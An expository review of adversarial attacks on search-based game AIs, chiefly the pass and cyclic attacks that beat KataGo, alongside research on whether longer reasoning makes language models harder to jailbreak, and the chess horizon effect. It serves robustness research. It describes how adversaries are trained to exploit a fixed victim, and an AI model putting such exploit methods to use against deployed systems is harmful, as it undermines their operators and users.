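# Whether search and inference-time computation protect capable agents from adversarial exploits

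## How agents combine learned judgement with search or reasoning

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) showed that KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, loses most of its games to a weak adversary even at ten million steps of search per move. Yet *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported that OpenAI's language models became harder to attack when they reasoned for longer.

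KataGo and language models that reason both combine a neural network with a slower procedure. The network, whose weights are fixed after training, supplies a fast learned judgement. The slower procedure uses further computation, called inference-time compute, on the decision at hand. In KataGo it is a search through possible continuations of the game, and in a language model it is a chain of written reasoning. Wang and colleagues draw the same parallel. They cite work in which language models simulate alternatives or reflect on their own output, and they describe KataGo's search as involving a substantial amount of both.

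### The Go a reader needs

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them. Stones of one colour that sit next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, meaning safe from capture, because the opponent would have to fill both eyes and can fill only one per turn. A group is dead if it cannot avoid capture, even while its stones are still on the board.

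A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The winner is the player who holds more of the board, counting stones and the empty points they surround. Human players agree on which stones are dead, but programs need a stricter method, so Wang and colleagues ran their matches under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score any final board mechanically.

In Go, a ring-shaped group is a loop of stones with enemy stones inside it. Like any group, it is captured when the opponent fills all its liberties, which lie along both its inner and outer edges. In the cyclic attack, the attacker sets up a small group, lures the victim into surrounding it, then surrounds the resulting ring and captures it before the victim defends. Amateurs learn to see the danger easily, but KataGo's networks rate such rings as safe when they are not.

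### Two networks and a tree

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The policy network gives every legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess at how promising the move is. The value network estimates how likely the player is to win from the current position. The two are branches of one network and share most of their layers. Neither searches future moves. KataGo learns both by playing against itself, as its creator Wu (2019) explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. The value network learns to predict who won each game, and the policy network learns to imitate the moves that the search favoured.

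That search is Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. It builds a tree with the current position at the root and possible continuations as branches, and it usually adds one position per pass. One pass is a visit, the unit in which Go programmers count thinking per move. AlphaZero made 800 passes per move during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a pass into four phases:

1. Selection. The program walks down from the root, choosing at each position the move with the highest score under the rule given below, until it steps past the edge of the tree.
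2. Expansion. It adds the new position to the tree. The rules of Go determine exactly what the board looks like there.
3. Evaluation. The networks run once on the new position and return a value and a set of move probabilities. If the game is over at that point, the program uses the actual result instead.
4. Backup. The program carries the value back up the path and updates the visit count and average value of every move along it.

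When the budget runs out, the program normally plays the move at the root with the most visits.

The selection rule, which *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) traces to a 2011 paper by Rosin, picks in position s the move

a = argmax over a of [ Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) ]

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has examined below move a, so it favours moves that have turned out well. The rest is a bonus for exploration. P(s,a) is the policy network's probability for the move. N(s) counts the visits to the position and N(s,a) the visits to that move, so the bonus grows slowly while the search visits other moves and shrinks each time it visits this one. The constant c sets how much the bonus weighs against the average; Wu used 1.1 in KataGo. At positions where the opponent is to move, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side but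 still takes the probabilities from the player's own policy network. KataGo's search therefore models its opponent as playing like KataGo, and it rarely visits replies to which the policy network gives a low probability.

An invented example shows how a wrong judgement can misdirect the search. Suppose the victim must play a defensive move, B, or lose a ring, but the networks favour another move, A. Move A has probability 0.9 and an average value of 0.95, on a scale where 1 is a certain win. Move B has probability 0.01 and an average value of 0.85. With c at 1.1 and 10,000 visits to the position, B gets about ten of them. With a million visits and the same averages, B gets a little over a hundred, so a hundredfold increase in search gives the right move only about ten times as many visits. The search can still switch to B if A's average falls, but that happens only once enough passes below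 A reach positions where the value network detects the loss or the game has ended.

Wu met a mild form of the problem while building KataGo. The search sometimes dropped good moves that it had tried at random because their first evaluation was poor. He changed the training searches to give every move tried at the root a minimum number of visits.

The search, then, replaces one evaluation by an average over many evaluations, all from the same network. Silver and colleagues give a reason to expect this to help. Deep networks make spurious errors, and averaging over a large subtree tends to cancel them, whereas the alpha-beta search of traditional chess programs, which assumes the best move for each side at every step, carries the largest errors up to the root. The argument depends on what kind of error the network makes. Write the network's estimate at the i-th position as the true value plus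 b + eᵢ, where b is an error common to the whole subtree and eᵢ is an error particular to that position, zero on average. The mean of n estimates is then off by

b + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n

If the particular errors are independent, the second part shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The first part does not shrink. A network that misjudges ring-shaped groups in general will misjudge the same ring in nearly every position that follows from the current one, so most of its error is in the first part, b. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) limits the usual claim that search improves on the policy network to cases where the value estimates are accurate enough. This condition does not apply to finished games, because the program reads their result off the board.

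### What a language model does with more compute

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing the probabilities for each new token from all the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought before it answers. As the chain grows, the network stays the same but has more text from which to compute its answer. A longer chain may include a second check of a sum, or a sentence comparing a suspicious instruction with the rule it would break. Zaremba and colleagues studied two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They increased inference-time compute by allowing the models to reason more, without adversarial training on the tasks they studied and without giving the models information about the attacks.

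A chain of thought lacks several things that a tree search relies on. AlphaZero knows the rules perfectly and uses them to generate every position in its tree. A language model considering what would happen if it forwarded an email has only its own prediction, which comes from the same network whose judgement is in doubt. AlphaZero's selection rule also pushes the search towards neglected moves, even if slowly. A language model may write down an alternative and weigh it, but no formula makes it do so, and a long chain can follow one line of thought throughout.

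The lack of a final score matters as much. A Go search that goes deep enough reaches a final position that can be scored under the rules. Some language tasks have a similarly clear result. In one of Zaremba and colleagues' experiments, an attacker tried to make the model answer 42 to an arithmetic problem, and anyone can check whether it did. But for potentially harmful requests, they found that even human evaluators often struggled to agree on whether an answer broke the policy. In such cases, more reasoning does not lead to a definite result.

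Zaremba and colleagues argue that to respond safely under attack, a model must be able to tell the parts of its context apart, especially instructions from data. There must also be a specification of what is allowed, which the model has to know and apply to cases unlike those in its training. They claim a benefit from extra reasoning only in applying the specification, and only a partial one. They compare the model to a judge, who may rule better with more time but still needs a law to rule on.

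### Victims, adversaries and exploitability

Researchers call the agent under attack the victim. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular victim fail, and it need not play well in general. For example, the adversary that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs. Like any player, it can only place stones or pass, but it has trained against KataGo in advance. Wang and colleagues assume gray-box access, meaning the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read its weights. They also assume that the victim stays fixed while the attacker trains.

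Exploitability measures how badly a victim can do in the worst case. For a victim that plays policy π in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is

exploitability(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π) − v*

Here u(π′, π) is the average result that an opponent playing π′ gets against the victim, and v* is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players alternate colours, v* is zero. An adversary that wins 90 percent of its games averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.8 out of a possible 1.

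Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, too many for anyone to compute the best possible opponent, so every adversary that researchers train gives only a lower bound on an agent's exploitability. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack may fail only because the attacker was not good enough. The amount of search is also part of what defines the victim. KataGo has the same weights at one visit and at ten million visits, but these are different policies, and their exploitability can differ.

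An adaptive attacker, which develops its strategy against the defended system, is a stronger test of a defence than a fixed attacker, which reuses a strategy developed against an earlier system. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested both on a version of KataGo whose developers had added examples of the cyclic attack to its training. This version never lost to the original adversary. After further training against it, the same adversary's win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent with only a slight variant of the old strategy. The further training took 8 percent of the computation that had gone into the defence.

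Attacks on language models can also be either written in advance or adapted in response to earlier failures. They are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Zaremba and colleagues used both StrongREJECT, a published benchmark of prewritten attacks, and an automated attacker, built on a language model, that made up to 25 attempts on a problem and could see its earlier attempts. A low success rate for the benchmark attacks is much weaker evidence of safety than a low rate for an attacker that learns from its failures, but neither is an upper limit on what a better attacker could do.

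### Rate, removal and cost

Judging whether deliberation protects an agent means asking whether it lowers the failure rate, whether it eliminates the failure, and how much computation it requires. The answers may differ, since deliberation can make a failure rarer without eliminating it.

In Go, the cyclic adversary wins fewer games as KataGo searches more. Wang and colleagues suggest several possible causes besides better judgement. The adversary plans with a model of KataGo that leaves out KataGo's search, so the model becomes less accurate as the search grows. A KataGo that searches more also differs more from the victims the adversary trained against, and it may form fewer rings. To separate these effects, the researchers ran larger searches on positions where KataGo had made its losing mistake, and in most of them a large enough search found the right move. They conclude that extra search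 makes an agent more robust but cannot remove every weakness on its own.

Lowering the success rate of each attack can offer little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If deliberation cuts the chance of a successful attack from 80 percent to 5 percent per attempt, an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts still has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. The number of attempts depends on the setting, from one game for a tournament opponent to possibly thousands of tries for a chatbot user.

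Tseng and colleagues define inference-compute robustness as an agent's ability to overcome its weaknesses efficiently with additional compute at decision time. If every tenfold increase in visits halved the adversary's win rate, reducing it from 80 percent to 5 percent would take four such increases, or ten thousand times the computation on every move, even when nobody is attacking. The attacker may not need any additional computation. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, while the adversary that beats it uses 600 visits.

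## How Go adversaries beat KataGo at up to ten million visits per move

Training by self-play should make a program hard to exploit. When one copy finds a weakness in the other, the lost game becomes a training example, so weaknesses that are easy to find tend to disappear. Idealised versions of self-play provably end in a strategy no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to attack. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and training its best network at the time had taken the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100 GPU.

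The researchers also needed a way to tell an attack from good play, since a stronger Go program would beat KataGo too. Their test was whether the adversary could beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. The adversary met this test. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

### Training against a fixed KataGo

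The adversary trains by playing against a KataGo whose weights never change. It learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. Its network starts from random weights because gray-box access rules out copying KataGo's, and because the researchers thought a fresh start would favour finding weaknesses over producing another strong Go player. The network has 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40 and needs about a fiftieth of the arithmetic to evaluate a position.

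The adversary needs a search of its own, but ordinary MCTS would predict KataGo's replies from the adversary's network. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote Adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS. It applies the usual selection rule at the adversary's turns but asks KataGo for KataGo's replies. They tested several variants:

- A-MCTS-S samples each reply from the probabilities that KataGo's policy network gives. It models a KataGo without search almost exactly, and it underrates a KataGo that searches.
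- A-MCTS-S++ averages those probabilities over rotated and mirrored copies of the board, as KataGo does when it plays without search. This makes the model more accurate, at up to eight times the cost of simulating KataGo.
- A-MCTS-R runs a separate KataGo search at every KataGo turn in the adversary's tree. With the right settings it models the victim perfectly, apart from the randomness in KataGo's own search. But an adversary with 600 visits would need roughly 2.5 million evaluations per move to model a KataGo with 4,096.

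The team trained its adversaries with A-MCTS-S to avoid that computation. The adversary's value network still learns from the results of games against the real victim, so it can learn which traps work on a KataGo that searches.

A randomly initialised network loses nearly every game to a strong KataGo, and a player that always loses gets little guidance from the results. KataGo's training method helps because it also teaches the network to predict things like which player will own each point at the end, which it can learn even from lost games. The team also used a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong victims. For the cyclic attack, it began with an early, small KataGo network without search. The adversary moved on to a later network each time it won more than half its games. Once the adversary reached the strongest network, the team increased that network's search in steps from one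 visit per move to 131,072. After the first of these steps, the adversary had to win 75 percent of its games before the next increase.

### The pass attack

The first adversary from this procedure won 99.9 percent of its games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13 percent of KataGo's. It secures one corner of the board and leaves stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, KataGo gets no points for an empty region that borders enemy stones, so the adversary wins.

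KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 such games. After its final move, its value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent, and the predicted margin of victory averaged about 135 points. KataGo was actually one move from losing by about 86 points.

Human players would have removed the adversary's stray stones as dead and given KataGo the win. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues, who had published a different attack on KataGo, object that the adversary therefore still loses by any realistic judgement. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had trained under these scoring rules among others, that they had set it to play by them, and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style endings. Wu, KataGo's creator, estimated that between a few percent and 20 percent of its training games used such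 rules. The objection matters to anyone who wants to beat KataGo on a public server, but it does not explain why KataGo put its chance of winning at 99.5 percent in a game it was about to lose under the rules in force.

A small amount of search protects KataGo from the pass attack. An adversary that won every game against KataGo without search won only 15 percent when KataGo used 8 visits. With A-MCTS-R, which models those 8 visits correctly, it still won 88 percent, but its win rate fell to 8 percent at 16 visits and it could not exploit KataGo at all from 32 visits upwards. Search can easily detect the mistake because two consecutive passes end the game, so a tree that follows KataGo's pass with the adversary's pass reaches a finished board with a true result.

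Wang and colleagues also added a hand-written rule, the pass defence, that forbids KataGo to pass while it has any legal move outside territory that is already completely secure. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games, and KataGo's ordinary strength barely changed, with the defended version winning 461 of 1,000 games against the undefended one at 2,048 visits each. But the rule introduced a new weakness. In a position called a seki, two groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The defended KataGo has to play and lose them, and another adversary that the team trained learned to set up such positions.

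### The cyclic attack

The team then repeated the training against the defended KataGo, which produced the cyclic adversary. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo's network, but only about a million games, less than 2 percent of KataGo's 57 million. Most of the GPU time went to running KataGo's side of the games, which takes longer the more visits KataGo makes.

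An expert Go player on the team reviewed games from successive stages of the training. Early on, the adversary won with various tactical tricks, mostly against weak early networks. After about 220 million training steps, it consistently beat the strongest network playing without search. It did this by leaving a large KataGo group short of liberties, surrounded by stones that KataGo could have captured but often didn't. The same method won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mainly on rings, but it began to win consistently against KataGo with search only near 500 million steps. Search therefore stopped at least one attack that worked on the strongest network, but further training against stronger search produced an attack that still worked.

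The final adversary used 600 visits per move in every match below. "Pass defence" refers to the hand-written rule about passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Pass defence | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | No | 50 | 72% |

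Search helps KataGo, but it takes a very large amount of computation. Between 4,096 and ten million visits per move, KataGo's win rate against the adversary rose from about 3 percent to 28 percent while its computation rose about 2,400-fold. The adversary's results imply that the undefended KataGo's exploitability, which has a maximum of 1, is at least about 0.95 at 4,096 visits and at least 0.44 at ten million.

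The last two rows are rough estimates. With 50 games each, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 69 to 91 percent for the 82 percent result and about 58 to 84 percent for the 72 percent result. These ranges overlap too much to tell from the matches alone how much the last tenfold increase in search helped KataGo. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the team also had to split the searches across parallel threads, 10 at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. For a given number of visits, more threads usually make a program somewhat weaker, so KataGo might have done a little better with the same visits made one after another. The main finding still holds, because even at the bottom of the lower range the adversary wins more than half its games.

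No human could expect to beat these victims in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, ranks among the world's top 500 players with 8 visits, and is superhuman beyond 128 visits. With 512 visits, they estimate its Elo rating, which is computed from game results, at about 4,500, when the best human's was 3,845. They base these estimates on a chain of comparisons starting with ELF OpenGo, a program that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The comparisons assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This assumption fails for the adversary, so the ratings are a fair guide to KataGo's strength only against opponents who play normal Go.

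A search of ten million visits per move is far too slow for practical use. If KataGo searched for an hour on each of its moves, a 300-move game would last more than six days. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as many visits per move in its matches against professionals.

### KataGo's confidence while it loses

One game that the team's expert analysed, against KataGo with 1,600 visits, shows how late KataGo detects the threat. The adversary opened poorly, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before the tenth move. At move 20 the adversary began setting up a small group in one quarter of the board that was dead by normal standards. From move 74 it used those stones to start an encirclement, and over roughly the next hundred moves it slowly closed in on a KataGo group that had formed a closed loop. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the group with a simple move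 that the expert thought even a person with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere. KataGo could not recover after that, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. In some games it swings wildly between winning and losing before it settles. The adversary's estimates move much more slowly and stay less extreme. A rule that rationed search by making KataGo search longer whenever a game looked close would have used less computation on the moves that lost these games.

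A network of this kind passes information between neighbouring points, layer by layer, so information can travel all the way round a ring. Wu hypothesises that the error arises because the network cannot detect when the information has returned to a point already counted. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe, whatever its real condition.

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of such an error inside the network. They compared pairs of positions in which changing a stone or two broke the ring but left the state of the game almost the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. In the version that the adversary had trained to beat, the clearest internal difference appeared at layer 26, where two or three channels (grids of numbers covering the whole board) changed at nearly every point. When they moved a stone in a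 position whose ring was already broken, those channels showed nothing unusual. The comparison supports the view that the network treats rings as a special case and gets them wrong, but it does not test whether double counting is the reason.

### Other programs and a human attacker

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and it planned its moves by using KataGo's policy network to predict its opponent's replies. Wang and colleagues tested it, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies.

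The adversary is closely fitted to the network it trained against. A version trained against the strongest KataGo network did poorly against a much earlier one, and vice versa. The team's expert thinks the early network may have escaped partly by luck, because it made many unnecessary defensive moves and some happened to save the group under attack.

The strategy transferred better when a human played it than when the adversary did. The expert, Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and then played the attack without a computer's help. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and he won 14 of 15 games on KGS against the strongest bot then available there, a KataGo set up by someone outside the team. He also won after giving that bot a nine-stone head start. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional with that head start would almost certainly beat any human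 or machine. Other players have since used the ring strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

Human replication is stronger evidence of a general weakness than the trained adversary's transfer rates. Pelrine could not query the victim's network during a game and did not repeat a memorised sequence of moves, so the weakness lies in a kind of position, not in one particular arrangement of stones. Keeping a program private also protects it less than an operator might expect, because gray-box access to one open program was enough to find the strategy, and players then used it against other programs without such access.

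### Why the adversary does not need more search

Against a KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, the adversary did best with 128 to 600. More visits did not raise its win rate and may have lowered it. The pass adversary also gained nothing from more visits against a KataGo with 8 visits. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the adversary's strategy, which it learned in training, does not benefit from looking further ahead.

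The way the adversary models KataGo probably adds to the effect. A-MCTS-S assumes that KataGo plays without search, so additional visits refine the adversary's plan against a weaker opponent than the one it faces. The team's expert examined ten games that the adversary had lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let it escape. Some of these mistakes happened because the adversary's model of KataGo predicted that it would not defend, so the adversary did not treat the capture as urgent.

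Modeling KataGo more accurately corrected such mistakes where adding visits to the earlier search had not. In one set of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the adversary lost nine, five of them after blundering from a winning position. The team replayed those five positions with A-MCTS-R, still at 600 adversary visits, and varied the number of visits simulated for KataGo. The adversary found the right move in all five. Ten simulated visits were enough in two positions and 100 in a third, while the other two needed 10,000 and 100,000. Simulating 100 visits takes about 60,000 evaluations per move, far fewer than KataGo's million. If the adversary had won the three games where 100 simulated visits were enough, it would have won 44 of the 50 games instead of 41.

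An attacker could achieve higher win rates than those in the table with the same network. Part of KataGo's improvement at high visit counts comes from the adversary's inaccurate model of it, and an attacker can correct much of that inaccuracy with far less compute than the defender uses.

### An attack on a replica of AlphaZero

At least one program of KataGo's type had lost this way before. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues set out to measure how badly an agent does against its worst possible opponent. If one player's strategy never changes, ordinary reinforcement learning can train the other player to exploit it, because the fixed player is part of the environment. Their method adds a tree search that uses the fixed opponent's policy to choose that opponent's moves.

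The method was first tested on games small enough for a computer to calculate the best possible attack exactly. Against an opponent that moved at random, the trained attacker earned at least 95 percent of the achievable result in most games, including Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, and small versions of the board game Scotland Yard. These tests show that the method finds large weaknesses in weak opponents, but they cannot show how close it comes to the best attack on a strong Go program, because nobody knows what that attack is.

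The strong Go program was DeepMind's replica of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker won 90 percent of its games when the replica played without search and 65 percent when it used 800 visits. By the same measure as before, the replica's exploitability was at least 0.8 without search and at least 0.3 with it. Using 800 visits lowered the attacker's win rate by 25 percentage points, whereas using 4,096 visits lowered the cyclic adversary's win rate against KataGo by fewer than five. This does not show that the replica is more robust than KataGo, because the adversaries' training also matters. Wang and colleagues trained theirs against KataGo with progressively more visits, up to 131,072, and after about a third of the total training computation it won only 65 percent of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

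The replica's strength at 800 visits is uncertain. The program is private and had never played KataGo or a human, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength indirectly. One chain of comparisons, through the weak program GNU Go, placed it around 300th in the world. Another, through the open program Pachi, placed it either near the top 100 or almost level with the best human, depending on the version of Pachi. A third, through DeepMind's earlier programs, put it slightly above Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. The attack on the replica therefore left open the possibility that enough search for clearly superhuman play would protect an agent, which the cyclic attack on KataGo ruled out.

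### Positions with one or two added stones

Lan and colleagues attacked strong programs without training an opponent. They took a position from a recorded game, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and checked whether the program now chose a move that even a beginner could see was bad.

The work lies in making "no difference" precise without a human judge at every step. They used an examiner, a strong program with 800 simulations per position (their word for visits), whose estimate of the win rate in position s is V(s). The altered position s′ counts as equivalent to s if the same player is to move and

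|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ η

for a small threshold η. When they add two stones, each one must also be meaningless by itself, which means that it changes the estimate no more than passing would. For Go they allowed such stones only inside territory that already belonged to one of the players, where a person can easily see that they achieve nothing. The attack succeeds if the program's move in s was sound but its move a in s′ gives away a large amount by the examiner's estimate, so that |Q(s′,a) − V(s′)| exceeds a second, larger threshold.

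Lan and colleagues added two stones to Go positions and misled the networks of four AlphaZero-style programs more than 90 percent of the time when the programs played without search. They misled KataGo with 50 simulations on 58 percent of positions from AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. More simulations generally made the attack harder. Amateur players reviewed the adversarial examples and confirmed that the program's move was plainly inferior in 90 percent of them.

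In one position, Black can kill a large white group by playing on the bottom edge, and KataGo finds the move. Adding two irrelevant stones far from the fight makes KataGo, with 50 simulations, play elsewhere to rescue four of its own stones. The policy network now gives the winning move such a low probability that the search never discovers its value.

Even the examiner could misjudge the altered boards at 800 simulations. To correct for this, Lan and colleagues gave it a hint by making it evaluate the position after the move that had been best in the original game. They kept that estimate if it was better for the player to move. That the hint helps suggests the search had overlooked the right move in these cases but could judge it well enough once forced to consider it. The cyclic attack involves a further error that such a hint may not correct, because the value network itself rates the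 doomed ring as safe.

Wang and colleagues doubt that the added stones represent a realistic threat. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, so an added stone of KataGo's colour implies that KataGo has just chosen a pointless move. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. This is a fair objection about who could carry out the attack, but it doesn't change the finding that two irrelevant stones can hide an obvious winning move from a search of 50 simulations.

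## The horizon effect and losses that lie beyond a search's reach

Chess programmers encountered losses beyond a search's reach half a century before anyone attacked KataGo. Programs of the early 1970s looked about five plies ahead, a ply being one move by one player. They scored the position at the end of each line of play with a static evaluation, a formula that mostly counted the pieces left on the board. They then chose a move by minimax, which assumes that each side always picks its best option. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, noticed that this design produces a characteristic kind of mistake. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) named it the horizon effect and traced it to the way the evaluation interacts with the rules for stopping the search. Anything the evaluation cannot detect in the position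 where the search stops has no influence on the program's move.

### Pushing a loss out of sight

The simplest case of the horizon effect occurs in a one-ply search. If White's queen can take a rook that Black defends, a program that stops searching right after the capture evaluates White as a rook ahead, although Black can take the queen on the next move.

The main example in Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), is subtler. White has a bishop near the edge of the board that Black's pawns are about to trap. The program searches three plies and then follows up any captures. It first tries moving the bishop back one square. Black advances a pawn that attacks the bishop again and cuts off its last retreat, White plays some move on the third ply, and the evaluation counts the bishop as lost.

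The program then tries pushing a central pawn so that it attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and the material is even. Black does better to capture the pawn, and White then moves the bishop back. The search stops there, at three plies. Black can still trap the bishop by advancing a pawn, but the evaluation leaves that move out because it isn't a capture. The program therefore scores the line as if White had lost a pawn but saved the bishop.

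One move later the bishop is in the same danger and White is a pawn down. The program now gives up a rook for a black bishop, a poor exchange, because this again leaves the bishop's retreat as the last ply of the search. The program scores each sacrifice as its best move because the loss of the bishop no longer appears in that part of the tree. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

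He called this the negative horizon effect. In the positive horizon effect, the program takes a gain too early because it only counts gains that fall inside the search. In one of his endings, White can promote a pawn without giving anything up by first moving a bishop to a better square, but this takes more than the three plies the program searches. The program pushes the pawn at once, and Black gives up a knight to stop it. White is still ahead, but winning is now much harder.

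An opponent who understands the effect can exploit it. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 article, describes a test against a commercial chess computer of the time. White had only a bishop against a knight and some pawns. White's king could immediately take the knight, which stood in a corner, but doing so would lose the game because Black's king would then have time to support the pawns. Friedel moved his king one square away instead. The computer began with the winning king move but found that White could then return and take the knight, so it gave up a pawn to postpone the capture. Two moves later it gave up another, which was enough for White to draw. If the white king had stayed next to the knight, the computer would have found the knight's loss unavoidable, ignored it and won. Friedel's move delayed the capture just enough that a small sacrifice could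 push it past the last ply of the computer's search.

### Repairs that wait for a signal

The standard fix is quiescence search. When the search reaches its depth limit, the program checks whether the position is quiet. If captures are available, it plays them out and scores the resulting position. This corrects the mistake with the queen and the rook. The extra search is practical only because it considers a few kinds of move, usually captures and sometimes checks. This restriction also limits what it can find, and the program that loses its bishop does so even with quiescence search.

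Programmers also extended selected lines. Greenblatt's program of 1967, and later one from Northwestern University, searched each new best line two plies further to see whether the reason for preferring it still held. In the bishop example, two more plies show that the pawn move that traps the bishop is still coming. But a threat that takes two or more moves to carry out can still go undetected. According to Berliner, developers seldom noticed this because such threats were rare at their programs' level of play. He concluded that merely shifting the horizon could not solve the problem.

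Berliner's own program used the same rules in every part of the search, so that no kind of move dropped out near the end. He also proposed keeping a description of each bad outcome the search found, so that the final evaluation could test whether the danger had really gone. In 1992, however, the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called the horizon effect an unresolved defect of chess programs, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

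All of these methods spend extra computation where something marks a position as unsettled, such as an available capture, a new best line, or a danger the search has found elsewhere. The programmer has to know what an unsettled position looks like. In Go, the textbook case is the ladder, a chase in which one player keeps extending a group that is one move from capture and the other keeps closing it in, sometimes across the whole board. A shallow search rates the escape as a success because the group is still on the board when the search stops. KataGo doesn't rely on search for this, but uses hand-written code to work out which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder and gives the network the answer as part of its input. Wang and colleagues credit KataGo's changes to the AlphaZero design, including this one, with protecting it from some weaknesses known in earlier programs. But this approach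 only works for patterns that programmers have already recognised.

In the cyclic attack, KataGo's estimated chance of winning tends to collapse only just before its ring of stones is captured, so a rule that extended the search whenever this estimate changed sharply would often take effect too late to save the ring.

### A horizon set by probability

MCTS has no fixed depth limit. It can follow one line for dozens of moves and examine another only once, so how deep it searches depends on how it distributes its visits. This distribution is easy to estimate from the selection rule.

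Suppose c = 1, and the policy network gives a necessary move a probability of 0.01. Suppose also that the move's average value is 0.5 below that of the favoured move. The search tries the move again only when its exploration bonus makes up that difference. If we ignore the favoured move's own bonus, which is small, the number of visits n settles where

0.01 · √N / (1 + n) = 0.5, which gives n = 0.02 · √N − 1

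N is the number of visits to the position. The last column below is for another such move, with the same probability and value gap, in the next position.

| Visits to the position | Visits to the unlikely move | Visits to a second unlikely move right after it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 0 |
| 10,000,000 | 62 | 0 |

The second move gets no visits because its position receives only the visits in the middle column. The bonus for an untried move with a probability of 0.01 reaches 0.5 only after its position has received 2,500 visits. To send 2,500 visits through the first unlikely move, the search would need about 16 billion visits in total. For three such moves in a row, it would need about 6 × 10²³. In a game against the cyclic adversary, some of these unlikely moves may be the adversary's, because KataGo's search predicts its opponent's replies with KataGo's own policy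 network.

In KataGo's actual rule, Wu chose a more generous starting value for untried moves, which is the average value of the position they are played from, minus at most 0.2. In the example, the search would then first try the move after a few hundred visits instead of about 2,500. After that, the network's evaluation of the move replaces the starting value, and if it really is 0.5 lower, the slow schedule above applies again. A second unlikely move would still have to wait until the whole search had made hundreds of millions of visits. During training, KataGo also adds random noise to the move probabilities, but only at the root of the tree, so the noise does not help the search find an unlikely reply further down.

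The example assumes that the gap in value never changes. A real search does better if the first few visits to the unlikely move return high values, or if the favoured move starts to look worse. Neither happens quickly in the cyclic attack, because the value network rates the ring as safe in almost every position the search reaches.

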